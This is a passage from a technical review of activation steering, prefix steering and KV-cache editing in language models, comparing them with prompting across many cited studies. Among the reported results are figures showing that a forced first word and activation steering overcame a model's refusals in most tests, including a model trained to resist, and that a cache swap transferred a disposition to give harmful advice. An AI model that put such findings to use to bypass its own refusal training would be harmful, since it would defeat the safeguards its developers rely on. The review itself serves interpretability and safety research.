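Rescaling could by itself explain the weaker effect. Suppose the zero-shot vector is (3, 0), and only the first entry affects the persona. A many-shot vector of (3, 4) contains just as much of the persona, but its length is 5. Rescaling it to length 3 gives (1.8, 2.4), which steers 40 per cent less. Bigelow and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave the cause open. In practice, users can choose the strength freely, so a fairer comparison would tune it for each vector and then measure the behaviour at equal coherence.

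*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* made a broader comparison on Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of questions. It built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five demonstrations or the answer itself. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well overall, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. Including demonstrations in the extraction prompt therefore brought no clear advantage in these tests.

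### Equal log odds, different hidden states

Even if 16 demonstrations and a steering vector both produce log odds of 2 on a question, the hidden states can differ, as they can for two steering vectors with the same effect on the output. With w = (1, 0) and k = 0, for example, the states (2, 5) and (2, −3) both have log odds of 2. A later layer or a different question that depends on the second entry would give very different results for the two states.

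The distinction between prior and evidence doesn't settle the matter, because only their sum affects the answer. The formula would fit equally well if we described steering as a fixed amount of evidence, or a one-line instruction in the prompt as a change in the prior.

In a direct response to the belief model, Mishra and colleagues accept it as a useful abstraction but argue that the two methods are not equivalent inside the network. Besides the growing distance between prompted and steered states described earlier, they found that training could stop a forced first word from working while steering remained effective. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, forcing the reply to begin with a particular word overcame the model's refusals in 93 per cent of tests, and steering did so in 99 per cent. In a version trained to withstand disturbances to its hidden states, the forced word never worked, while steering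 still succeeded in 91 per cent. A forced first word is not a set of demonstrations, but the result shows that two interventions with nearly the same effect on behaviour can depend on different things inside the model.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, compared models' states when the same texts or images were given under two prompts, such as one asking for a story's topic and one asking for its emotion. They looked for a fixed mathematical rule that turned one layer's states under the first prompt into its states under the second. They then applied the rule to new inputs, overwrote the last prompt token's state with the result, and let the model answer.

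The simplest rule was to add the same vector to every state, as constant steering does. This made the answers more like those under the second prompt. But it left the distances between the states unchanged, so it couldn't bring two sad stories closer together or move a sad story away from a happy one, as the second prompt did. Cheng and Kriegeskorte needed an affine map to come close to this new grouping. An affine map multiplies each state by a matrix before adding a vector, and using one also improved the answers further.

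Steering can also change answers it was not meant to affect. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate stories for six emotions after each sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised anger ratings and lowered happiness ratings, and side effects were generally larger for emotions that the model's own ratings placed close together. A sad passage in the story might also shift several ratings, but by amounts that depend on what happens in it. Testing whether a vector reproduces the passage's effect would therefore require comparing all six ratings, because a strength chosen to match the sadness rating could still give the wrong anger rating.

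## Steering a few tokens and letting the effect carry forward

Someone who steers a model has to choose when to stop as well as how strongly to steer. Constant steering usually continues at every generated token, whereas a prompt acts once, through the keys and values it leaves in the cache. A vector that worked the same way would be more like a prompt and might interfere less with the rest of the text. Zhu and Zhu study this possibility with a proof about single attention heads and experiments in which they steer a few tokens and then stop.

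### One token doing the work of two

The proof compares two ways of changing the input to one attention head. Prompting appends a token p after the user's last token, t. Steering leaves p out and adds a vector r to the hidden state of t. All other states stay the same, and a later token with a fixed query vector attends to the result.

A head's output is a weighted average of values, so it will be the same in both cases if the steered t contributes as much as t and p did together. That requires two changes:

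- The value of t has to become the average of the two original values, weighted by the attention each received.
- The exponential of t's score has to equal the sum of the two original exponentials.

In the earlier example, three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a prompt adds a fourth token, p, with a score of 2. If t is the token with a score of 0, the exponentials of the scores of t and p are 1 and 7.39, so p receives 88 per cent of the attention that goes to the two tokens. Steering must therefore give t a value made up of 12 per cent of its own and 88 per cent of p's, and raise its score from 0 to ln 8.39, or 2.13.

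Moving t's hidden state 88 per cent of the way towards p's gives exactly the right value. It also moves the score 88 per cent of the way from 0 to 2, which gives 1.76. The missing 0.37 has to come from a direction z that changes the score without changing the value. The full vector is

r = s(h_p − h_t) + cz

where h_p and h_t are the hidden states of the two tokens, s is p's share of the pair's attention, and c is the amount of z that supplies the missing score.

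The theorem requires only that some direction in the hidden state changes the score but not the value, and this condition is easy to meet. In Llama-3.1-8B, the hidden state has 4,096 numbers and each head's value has 128, so at least 3,968 independent directions leave the value unchanged, and only one of them has to affect the score.

### Which later tokens keep the match

This r is right for one query vector, but each later token has its own. The match still holds if p's weight relative to t's and the factor by which steering multiplies t's weight both stay the same. Both depend on the query vector only through its dot products with two other vectors, the difference between the keys of p and t and the shift that r causes in t's key. The query vector can therefore change in any direction perpendicular to both vectors without breaking the match, which leaves at least 126 free dimensions if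 it has 128 entries.

The other two dimensions, however, determine how strongly a token attends to the prompt. Suppose a later token's query vector gives p a score of 0 instead of 2, while t's original score stays at 0. A prompted head would then draw equally on the values of t and p. The steered token's value was fixed in advance, so it still supplies a mixture with 88 per cent of p's value. Zhu and Zhu prove that the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query vector moves in those two dimensions, and never exceeds the largest distance between any two of the original values.

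Longer prompts leave the query vector less freedom to vary. One steering vector, even if shared by several steered tokens, can still match the effect of several prompt tokens for a single query vector. But each additional prompt or steered token has its own key, so the query vector's dot product with one more key difference has to stay constant. A prompt of 127 tokens and one steered token can restrict the query vector in all 128 dimensions. The proof then guarantees a match only for the original query vector, so it is a weak basis for replacing a prompt of 1,000 tokens. Tokens with similar keys restrict the query vector less, so some long prompts may be easier to match than this count suggests.

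Zhu and Zhu checked these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, an open model, using its real attention calculation, which includes the normalisation and token positions that the proof leaves out. The matching set had fewer dimensions with more prompt tokens or more steered tokens. In another test, they fitted a vector to match four prompt tokens by steering one input token and three generated ones, then disturbed the query vector. The error was very small without disturbance and grew with distance from the matching set. Errors also tended to be larger with longer prompts or more steered tokens. The disturbances were artificial, so the test doesn't measure how far real query vectors move during a response.

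### From one head to a whole model

Matching every head in a layer is much harder than matching one. In Llama-3.1-8B, a steering vector has 4,096 adjustable numbers. One head's output has only 128 numbers to match, but the layer's combined attention output has 4,096, which leaves no spare numbers in the vector.

Zhu and Zhu give a counterexample with two heads, in which prompting changes both outputs to −0.42. A vector can produce this output in either head alone, but no single vector can produce it in both. The part of the vector that lowers the value in one head also lowers the attention score in the other, so lowering both values makes both heads attend less to the steered token. Steering can sometimes still match prompting exactly if the heads' errors cancel when the model combines their outputs.

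The theorem also assumes that the hidden states are fixed, whereas steering at one layer changes the states that every later layer receives. Because r depends on the prompt, the context and the token attending to them, calculating it requires the hidden states produced with the prompt, which the vector is supposed to replace.

Zhu and Zhu therefore used an ordinary difference-in-means vector for their practical experiments. To connect it to the theory, they solved for a vector that matches a safety prompt's attention output across all heads at the first generated token. This vector's cosine similarity with the difference-in-means vector was positive at every layer they evaluated. They call the two "highly correlated" in the main text but describe the alignment as only partial in the appendix. The theorem motivates the experiments but doesn't explain their results.

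### Prefix steering

In prefix steering, Zhu and Zhu add the steering vector at the last prompt token, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then let the model generate the rest without steering. They tested prefixes of one and five tokens on Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion. Three of the five tasks were to refuse harmful requests, respond positively and respond politely. The other two were to give the final answer to a mathematics problem in a particular format.

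They measured retained ability with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, for the first three tasks, and with the share of correct mathematical answers for the other two. They used 50 separate examples to choose the layer and steering strength that gave the strongest control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's ability.

Steering one or five tokens often gave much of the control of steering every token, and the model retained more ability. Steering five tokens gave stronger control than steering one, but generally preserved less ability. Steering every token gave the strongest control in some settings. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the answer formats, but steering controlled safety and the other format better. Zhu and Zhu plot these scores without listing the values, so it is hard to judge how large the differences are.

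The choice of strengths may also have favoured short prefixes. For additive steering, Zhu and Zhu tried only 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10 times the average length of a hidden state. If steering every token is too weak at 0.1 and harmful at 1, its best strength lies somewhere in between, and a finer search could narrow the gap between steering every token and steering a short prefix.

#### A format that appears at the end

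The mathematics tasks are the best test of whether the effect lasts, because the model has to produce the required format after its reasoning. One task asks for "The answer is" followed by the answer in a LaTeX box, and the other asks for the same line in plain text. The vector, which is meant to replace the format instruction, is the average difference over 50 problems between the last prompt token's state with the instruction and without it.

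Brief steering still influenced the final line in a test on 400 other problems, with up to 4,096 generated tokens each. Prompting worked well for boxed answers, but steering worked better for plain ones. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models tend to box mathematical answers, so the plain format goes against that tendency. If so, the vector counteracted the tendency better than the instruction it came from.

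### Trading duration for strength

Some of the effect of steering many tokens can come from steering one token harder. Suppose a vector r is added at strength λ to a set of tokens S. To get the same total change in value by steering only token j, its strength has to be

β = λ × (attention on all tokens in S) / (attention on token j)

If 128 steered tokens receive equal attention and λ is 0.1, then β is 12.8. With unequal attention, β depends on which token is steered. Suppose two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention. Steering only the first takes a strength of 4λ to match the effect of steering both at λ, while steering only the second takes 1.33λ.

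The formula is exact if steering doesn't change the attention weights. Otherwise the error depends on how much r changes the attention scores. Zhu and Zhu compared one steered token with 128 tokens steered at strength 0.1 in OLMo 3 7B. Of the strengths they tried, the predicted β gave the smallest average difference in attention output. In the behavioural tests, greater strength also partly made up for a shorter prefix, whereas making full steering stronger added little safety and reduced ability much more.

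The formula covers only the effect of steered tokens on later ones. Steering every token also changes each new token's own state, which a stronger push at the last prompt token can't reproduce. A perfect match to full steering may not be desirable anyway, since it could bring back the loss of ability.

Evidence from other experiments is mixed on whether steering fewer tokens allows stronger steering. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used strengths of up to 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a LLaMA model when steering only the last prompt token, but only up to 3 in both models when steering all tokens. The limits were also 50 and 80 when steering all generated tokens, and only 5 in both models when steering the entire prompt. The number of steered tokens therefore can't explain the limits by itself, and disturbing the user's question may matter more.

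### Letting the strength fade

Reducing steering over time came before prefix steering. *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition* (Scalena, Sarti and Nissim, June 2024) compared three schedules on Mistral 7B: steering only the first generation step, steering every step at the same strength, and steering every step at a strength that fell linearly to zero. The vectors changed the output of every attention head, and each generation step had its own vector.

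Steering the first step alone mostly failed, except for safety and formality, which the model already showed by default. Changing the response language hardly worked. In one example, the vector was supposed to make the model answer an English question in Italian. The steered step produced "Due", Italian for "two", but the model then treated it as English and continued with "to the arid climate".

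Constant steering kept the model writing in Italian, but at four times the strength the output was nonsense made of Italian words. The fading schedule generally kept the desired property with less damage to fluency. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) later proposed a similar schedule after constant steering made a model repeat the word "Since".

These failures are compatible with Zhu and Zhu's results, because the tasks and interventions differ. A refusal or a polite opening sets up the sentences that follow, but after one Italian word that also exists in English, the text can continue in either language. Zhu and Zhu also searched for the best layer and allowed shifts up to ten times the average length of a hidden state, while Scalena and colleagues used at most four times the natural difference between contrasting examples.

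Scalena and colleagues also proposed setting the strength separately at each step. Their method calculates the next-token probabilities with and without steering and uses the KL divergence between them as the strength, up to a maximum. Once the response is clearly in Italian, the vector changes the probabilities less, so the strength falls. The method requires extra passes through the model.

On OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared their short prefixes with this method, another adaptive method, and linear and exponential fading. The alternatives gave stronger control in several settings, but none consistently improved both control and retained ability. The exponential schedule still steered at 37 per cent of its initial strength after 128 tokens, so the comparison provides little evidence about schedules that fade within the first few tokens.

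### Vectors trained for a few prompt tokens

Bao and colleagues train a vector to steer only four prompt tokens, two at the start and two at the end. They add it at one layer and never steer the response. The table compares this with a vector trained with the same objective to steer every token. The scores are AxBench's overall ratings, which run from 0 to 2 and combine ratings for concept, fluency and relevance. The accuracy figures and the scores for long prompts come from school mathematics problems preceded by five worked examples, which make the prompts about 1,000 tokens long. The model had to bring in the concept while solving the problem.

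| Measure | Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, short prompts | Prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.060 |
| | Every token | 0.736 | 0.821 | 0.919 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.758 | 0.859 | 1.049 |
| Mathematics accuracy | No steering | 79.0% | 93.0% | 97.0% |
| | Prompt | 61.0% | 88.6% | 93.4% |
| | Every token | 10.7% | 8.6% | 6.6% |
| | Four prompt tokens | 50.5% | 68.4% | 78.2% |
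| Overall score, long prompts | Prompt | 1.029 | 1.333 | 1.472 |
| | Every token | 0.657 | 0.640 | 0.749 |
| | Four prompt tokens | 0.362 | 0.489 | 1.036 |

With short prompts, steering four tokens works slightly better than steering all of them. It also preserves far more of the model's mathematical ability, though less than prompting does. Some of the lost accuracy comes from the scoring. A model steered towards programming sometimes wrote code that would have calculated the right answer, and Bao and colleagues counted this as wrong.

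The main weakness of steering only four tokens appears with long prompts. In the two Gemma models, it brought the concept into the response much less often than steering every token did. The ratings for the concept alone were 0.33 and 0.51 with four tokens steered, compared with 1.18 and 0.96 with every token steered. One likely reason is that the four altered tokens compete with about a thousand others for attention. Qwen2.5-32B mentioned the concept about equally often with either method, so a larger model may make better use of a few altered tokens. Its overall score was higher with four steered tokens, mainly because its answers were more relevant, but prompting still scored much higher.

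Comparing how much ability each method retains is also incomplete unless the methods steer the model equally well. When Bao and colleagues halved the strength of the vector applied to every token, mathematics accuracy rose to 75.2 per cent in Gemma-2-9B and 82.0 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B, higher than with the four-token method. But when a prompt told the model to avoid the concept, the weaker vector had little effect, scoring 0.12 and 0.15, compared with 0.58 and 0.71 for the four-token method. The four-token method therefore kept more of its effect against an opposing prompt, for a similar loss of ability.

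Steering more of the prompt doesn't necessarily help. In a test of Qwen2.5-32B with ten concepts, steering the entire prompt gave the highest score for mentioning the concept (1.58, compared with 1.33 for steering four tokens) but a lower overall score than steering four tokens (0.88 compared with 1.16).

Bao (2026), in *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner*, points out that the tokens at the two ends mostly belong to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. These tokens hardly vary between questions, so a vector can change them without disturbing the question. In one of Bao's examples, steering every token with a vector for references to video made a small Gemma model write that a book "incorporates various videos". When Bao steered only the prompt tokens, the model described the book as a source of material for videos,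 which is at least possible.

Vectors trained to steer every token point in different directions from those trained to steer only a few prompt tokens, with cosine similarities below 0.25. Bao and colleagues conclude that users can't just take an existing vector and apply it only to the prompt. Zhu and Zhu do this with ordinary difference-in-means vectors, but only after searching again for a layer and strength. Their results suggest that an existing direction can be good enough, even if training would find a better one.

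### What carries the effect

Zhu and Zhu's results leave open whether the altered cache or the words already written carry the effect after steering stops. An experiment can separate the two by exchanging one while holding the other fixed. The tester lets the model write one solution with steering at the last prompt token and another without it. The model then reads each text twice, once with steering at that token and once without, stopping just before the final answer. This gives four measurements. With invented log odds for a boxed answer, they might be:

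| | Cache built without steering | Cache built with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Text written without steering | −3 | −2 |
| Text written with steering | 1 | 2.5 |

Here the steered text raises the log odds by 4 when the model reads it without steering. The steered cache raises them by 1 on the unsteered text and by 1.5 on the steered text. Both the text and the cache would contribute to the effect, but most of it would come from the text.

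In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on seven open models. Their steering vector was the difference between a model's activations on passages about pleasant states and on passages about unpleasant ones. Each model wrote six short passages about each of two "zones" with meaningless names, and steering was on only while it wrote about one of them. They then turned steering off and asked the model to choose a zone.

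When the model reread the same passages without steering, its choice still depended on the steering strength used when it wrote them, so the words carried some of the effect. Using the original cache instead shifted the choice further, although the text was identical. In a second version, the model wrote everything without steering, and Berg and Kaiser steered it only while it read the passages about one zone. The effect of the cache was almost the same as before. Random vectors of equal length had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

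An altered cache can therefore influence a later choice without any change in the text. The effect was robust in all seven models except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. But Berg and Kaiser steered every token in six turns of the conversation, which alters much more of the cache than prefix steering does. They also measured one short choice, so the result doesn't show that one altered token can control a long response.

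A smaller experiment comes closer to steering a single token. In *When Every Choice Is Correct*, Huang and Liu (2026) asked Qwen3-4B for a number between 1 and 30 and increased one value inside an MLP just before the answer. The answer changed from 17 to 15. Both answers begin with the token "1", and the intervention had ended before the model processed that token, so the model chose different second digits from the same text. Huang and Liu traced part of the effect by replacing selected cache entries and attention outputs. However, they had picked a prompt on which the model was close to switching answers, and the effect had to last for only one token. On another prompt, the intervention had an effect but didn't change the answer.

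The cache may matter less over longer stretches. *VERS* (2026) measured this in 789 answers, totalling 1.93 million tokens, from a model steered only at paragraph breaks. The vector strongly changed the probabilities of the tokens right after a break, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. It could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their probabilities changed very little. But even if the altered cache changed only one token in a thousand, a 1,000-token answer would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one changed token, which could then change the rest of the answer.

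#### Evidence from exchanging caches between models

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested whether the effects of fine-tuning carry forward through the cache for a prompt. They fine-tuned three models of four to eight billion parameters on 12 tasks, then had the original model write the whole answer, including the first word, using the fine-tuned model's cache for the prompt. The original model generally adopted conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests. Dispositions such as giving harmful advice also transferred substantially, but new abilities, such as converting sentences into a formal notation, mostly didn't.

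The German result indicates that a prompt's cache can carry the choice of language into a response, so the attempt to steer Mistral into Italian may have failed because it changed too little of the cache. In Loos and Eberle's tests, a few tokens also accounted for most of the transfer. For dispositions, including the last prompt token in the exchange made a large difference, which fits the success of steering that token.

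In a separate test, Loos and Eberle held the answer's text fixed and swapped the cache one token at a time. The original model's next-token probabilities moved towards the fine-tuned model's, with jumps at the same few tokens, so here too the cache had an effect separate from the text's. But fine-tuning changed the weights in every layer and could store different information at each token. A single steering vector is much more limited, so these results show what a prompt's cache can carry but leave open what one vector can add to it.

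Whether the text or the cache carries the effect probably depends on the behaviour. Tone and language show in every sentence, so the text the model has already written can sustain them. The format of a final answer may not show in the reasoning before it, unless the model mentions the format early. Zhu and Zhu's mathematics tasks would therefore be good for testing this by exchanging texts and caches. If the steered cache alone still produced the right format after hundreds of tokens of identical text, steering one token would have left something in the cache that works like an instruction.

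## Editing the stored keys and values instead

Prefix steering changes the cache only indirectly, by altering a hidden state. It is also possible to edit the cache directly, which allows many methods between a prompt and a steering vector. The one that best preserves the prompt's effect keeps every entry the prompt produced, and the most compact one shifts the keys and values of a single token.

### Reusing the prompt's own cache

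A prompt's keys and values don't depend on the question that follows, so a user can save them and load them before each new question. The model should then answer exactly as if it had just read the prompt. *Knowledge Packs* (Pustovit, 2026) tested this on questions that require facts from more than one article. Each model received two retrieved paragraphs per question, once as text and once as saved keys and values. With either form, Qwen3-8B answered 65.2 per cent of 500 questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 61.5 per cent of 200. All 700 pairs of answers were identical. Without the paragraphs, the models scored 28.4 and 29.5 per cent respectively.

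The match is easy to break. When Pustovit computed the cache from the bare paragraphs, without the chat template, accuracy fell to 59.2 per cent in Qwen and 56.0 per cent in Llama. Accuracy also depends on token positions. Joining two caches that each start at position 0 lowered accuracy on one type of question from 84.0 to 78.0 per cent, while computing the second cache with the first already loaded gave 84.5 per cent. In another test, where facts accumulated over several searches, text and cache differed by one question in 100 in one of eight comparisons. Pustovit calls this noise, but exactly equivalent methods would give identical results, so the formatting or the arithmetic must have differed somewhere.

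Pustovit also says the method delivers knowledge without using any tokens and with no limit on the number of facts, but this is true only of the text sent with each question. The loaded entries take up the same memory and context positions as the prompt's entries would, and every new token attends to them. For a collection of 5,000 facts, Pustovit stored the text and recomputed the cache for the one fact that each question needed.

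### Training new entries

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) introduced prefix tuning, which places trained keys and values in front of the text at every layer and leaves the model's weights unchanged. In principle, training could arrive at exactly the keys and values that any given prompt produces, but many possible prefixes match no prompt.

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, prove that a prefix can't change how much attention the query's own tokens get relative to one another within one attention layer. In the notation used earlier, the prefix changes the head's output from u' to w u' + b but has no influence on u'. They conclude that prefixes can bring out or combine skills the model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via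 Meta-Learning*, also argue from Bayesian theory that some tasks can't be achieved by any prompt and require changes to the model's weights.

This limit doesn't matter to someone who wants to replace a prompt, because the prompt has the same limit. The limit is also weaker in a deep model. Once a prefix has changed the tokens' states at one layer, the next layer computes different keys and query vectors from them, so the relative attention can change. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in large models but still perform badly. They attribute this to competition inside the softmax, where a long prefix draws attention away from the user's text and a long text leaves little attention for the prefix. They added a term outside the softmax, a trained matrix multiplied by a function of the token's query vector. This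 is close to the fixed matrix that a prompt reduces to under linear attention. With few training examples, their method beat prefix tuning by an average of 29.4 percentage points over six tests.

#### Compressing a long document

What the entries learn depends heavily on the training objective. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained short caches to stand in for documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. When they trained a cache to predict the document's own text, the model could recite it almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but answered other kinds of question poorly. Vectors trained to recite a text had a similar weakness. The version that worked uses conversations about the document:

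1. Fill the new cache with the keys and values of the document's first few hundred or thousand tokens.
2. Give the model a piece of the document and have it write a question or request about the piece, then a reply.
3. Run the same conversation with the new cache in place of the piece.
4. Adjust the cached keys and values to reduce the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities in the two runs.

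Training on the divergence trains the cache on the same quantity a tester would use to judge it. On a set of conversations about a grammar book, this method scored 33.5 on a measure of translation quality, compared with 24.9 for training on the words alone. The cache's starting point mattered even more. On questions about medical records, accuracy was 29.9 per cent when the cache started from random numbers, 51.3 per cent from the entries of random tokens, and 55.3 per cent from the beginning of the document.

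Eyuboglu and colleagues' trained caches matched the scores of the full document with 38.6 times less memory, averaged over their benchmarks. Methods that compress the cache without training it lost quality at twofold compression. Even when the scores match, the model may get different questions right with the trained cache than with the full document. The grammar book was almost four times longer than the model's context, so there was no full prompt to reproduce, but the trained cache still did as well as a hand-picked 60,000-token selection.

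#### Adding text to a few layers

*Memory Inception* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds extra entries from text without any training of this kind. It runs the model on a short instruction or a list of hints, keeps the keys and values at a few layers (five of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B), and lets selected attention heads read them alongside the conversation. Each head then mixes its ordinary output with what it retrieves from the added entries. The result again has the form w u' + b, where b is recalculated for every token, as is w in the full version. The Qwen version uses a fixed score for how well the conversation matches the query vector instead of calculating it, so its w is only an approximation.

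In their tests, this method usually did better than a steering vector. It did better than a prompt on some tasks and worse on others. On university physics problems, the model scored 73.9 per cent unaided, 75.4 with hints in the prompt and 76.9 with hints in the added entries. On applied mathematics, the scores were 61.0, 67.3 and 63.8, a recovered fraction of 0.44. In a timing test on 234 of the mathematics problems, hints in the prompt reduced the total output from 3.06 to 2.22 million tokens, while the added entries reduced it only to 3.04 million. On mathematics, the added entries reproduced part of the prompt's effect on accuracy and almost none of its effect on length. Liu and colleagues did not record whether the prompt and the entries contained exactly the same hints in each run, so differences in the hints could explain some of this gap.

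They also asked the model to change its manner partway through a conversation, for example from warm to assertive. In Qwen, the new manner scored higher than the old by 0.82 points with the added entries, 0.53 with a steering vector and 0.44 with a visible prompt, but the added entries also gave the lowest-quality replies. The prompt still contained the original instructions after the change, which partly explains its low score.

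The number of layers that need the entries depends on the behaviour. One layer was enough to make Qwen more agreeable, which is close to how it already behaves, but making it neurotic took ten or more.

### Cache steering

Belitsky and colleagues add no entries at all. They shift the keys and values that one token of the prompt already has, using average differences as in ordinary steering. Their main aim was to make small models reason step by step:

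1. Write pairs of prompts with the same demonstrations and the same final question. In one prompt the demonstrations include reasoning, and in the other they give only the answers.
2. At the last token, read the keys and values at every layer, subtract those of the second prompt from those of the first, and average over 100 to 400 pairs.
3. Run the model on a new question, with a neutral token such as a line break added at the end. This puts the entries of the token before it into the cache before the model starts to answer.
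4. Add the average differences to that earlier token's keys and values at every layer, with one strength for keys and another for values.
5. Generate the answer without further changes.

The table shows accuracy in per cent on some of the tests, which include school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and school mathematics (GSM8K):

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Reasoning prompt | Activation steering | Cache steering |
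|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.2-3B | 74.3 | 77.1 | 74.2 | 79.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama-3.1-8B | 83.1 | 85.0 | 84.6 | 85.6 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.2-3B | 68.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 76.3 | 77.6 | 76.5 | 75.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Llama-3.1-70B | 40.4 | 45.0 | not tested | 45.0 |
| MATH (part) | Llama-3.1-70B | 66.2 | 62.7 | not tested | 73.6 |

Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations of six smaller models and four tests, and it beat the reasoning prompt in 13. It helped least on GSM8K, perhaps because models already reason step by step on such problems. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's output from 185 to 207 tokens per answer on GSM8K, and from 178 to 315 on ARC-Challenge.

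These results don't show how much of a prompt's effect cache steering recovers. The reasoning prompt in the table is the single sentence "Let's think step by step", while the average differences come from prompts with up to a dozen worked demonstrations. Answering the question would require a comparison with those demonstrations in the prompt, and the results don't include one.

Cache steering can also make a model reason in a particular form, though not reliably. When a model with 360 million parameters was steered towards a numbered format, 95 per cent of its answers followed it, and when it was steered towards analogy, 90 per cent argued that way. Only 35 per cent followed the intended format when it was steered towards stating a strategy first, and many of the others repeated the word "Strategy" in a loop.

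#### What shifting a value does

In nearly all of these runs, the search for good settings chose a strength of zero for the keys. The results therefore come almost entirely from shifting values, which is simple to analyse. If a later token gives the edited token a share a of its attention in some head, and the edit adds cs to the value, that head's output changes by

a × c × s

The shift has a fixed direction, s, but its size depends on how much the later token attends to the edited one. An attention share of 0.2 produces a shift twenty times as large as a share of 0.01. A value edit resembles Heyman and Vandeputte's steering, which sets a separate strength for each token, except that here the model's attention determines the strength. Like a prompt's effect, the edit's effect can fade as the response grows and attention spreads over more tokens.

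Belitsky and colleagues are only partly right to argue that a single edit of fixed entries avoids the compounding that makes activation steering unstable. The edited entries stay fixed, but a later token picks up a shifted value at layer 1, carries the change into layer 2 and picks up another there. The changes can therefore still build up over the layers, and the repeated "Strategy" looks like a result of too much steering.

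Pustovit compared shifting the stored values with putting the source examples in the prompt. The shift was the average difference between the values for careful code, with error handling, and those for careless code. On 15 programming tasks, it raised a score for careful habits from 0.60 to 1.93 in Qwen3-8B and from 1.47 to 2.47 in Llama-3.1-8B. With the examples in the prompt, the scores were 3.67 and 3.80. The shift therefore recovered 43% of the prompt's gain in both models, though this figure is slightly too high because Pustovit chose the best strength on the same 15 tasks. In Qwen, editing only the middle third of the layers gave the full effect, and editing only the last third gave almost none. At a strength of 3, only a fifth of Qwen's programs were still valid code.

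### Why keys are harder to edit

When Pustovit shifted keys as well as values, only 27 per cent of outputs stayed coherent at a strength of 1. One reason is rotary position encoding, which most current models use to keep track of word order. The model rotates each key and query, but not the values, by an angle that grows with the token's position, so the dot product of a key and a query depends on the distance between their tokens.

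Suppose that keys have two entries and turn by 90 degrees at each position. A shift of (1, 0) in the unrotated key becomes (0, 1) at position 1, (−1, 0) at position 2 and (0, −1) at position 3. If we measure the shift at position 1 and add it at position 3, it points in the opposite direction from the shift we want. If the unrotated key is (1, 0) at both positions 1 and 2, subtracting the second rotated key from the first gives (1, 1), although only the position has changed. Real models rotate different pairs of entries at different speeds, so these errors are much larger in some parts of a key than in others.

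This may be why the strength for keys ended up at zero in Belitsky and colleagues' search. Their prompts with reasoning are longer than those without, so the last tokens of the two prompts are at different positions, and software normally caches keys after rotation. A simple solution is to compute the shift from unrotated keys, then rotate it to the position where it will be applied. Liu and colleagues store their added keys unrotated for this reason.

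Editing a key leaves less room for error than editing a value, even when the key is rotated correctly. An error in a value changes the output in proportion to the attention its token receives, but an error in a key changes the attention score, which is then exponentiated, and can move attention to a different token. If two tokens have scores of 5.0 and 4.8, an error of 0.3 in one score can change which token the head attends to more.

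### Passing a fact between two copies of a model

Carefulness and step-by-step reasoning are general habits, but Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, tested whether one copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B can pass a specific fact to another. One copy, the sender, reads a passage that contains the answer to a question. The other, the receiver, reads the same passage with the answer blanked out, and then gets some of the sender's internal state. In the cache tests, the receiver answered 18 per cent of 200 questions correctly with the blanked passage alone and 66.5 per cent with the full passage.

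**Adding the sender's cache entries** to the receiver's own let the receiver answer 55.5 per cent of the questions without any training, a recovered fraction of 0.77. Small trained changes to the receiver's query, key and value matrices raised accuracy to 69.5 per cent, which is not significantly different from its accuracy when reading the full passage. When the sender had read only the blanked passage, accuracy without training stayed near 18 per cent.

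**Substituting similar keys** failed. Deng and colleagues replaced the keys for the full passage with the most similar ones from 6,000 that the same model had produced on other texts. The substitutes had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the originals, but the receiver answered no questions correctly, compared with a score of 66.5 per cent with the exact keys. In six other models from three families, at most 0.8 per cent of answers were correct with the nearest available keys.

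**Overwriting hidden states** worked when the researchers supplied the right place. They found the tokens to overwrite by comparing the two passages, and tried several layers. At layer 12, accuracy on 120 questions was 56.7 per cent, compared with 20.0 for the blanked passage and 74.2 for the full one, so overwriting recovered 68 per cent of the accuracy lost by blanking. Deng and colleagues emphasise a different figure, also 74.2 per cent, which they describe as equal to reading the full passage. But that figure counts only questions that the receiver answers correctly with the full passage, so it should be compared with 100 per cent.

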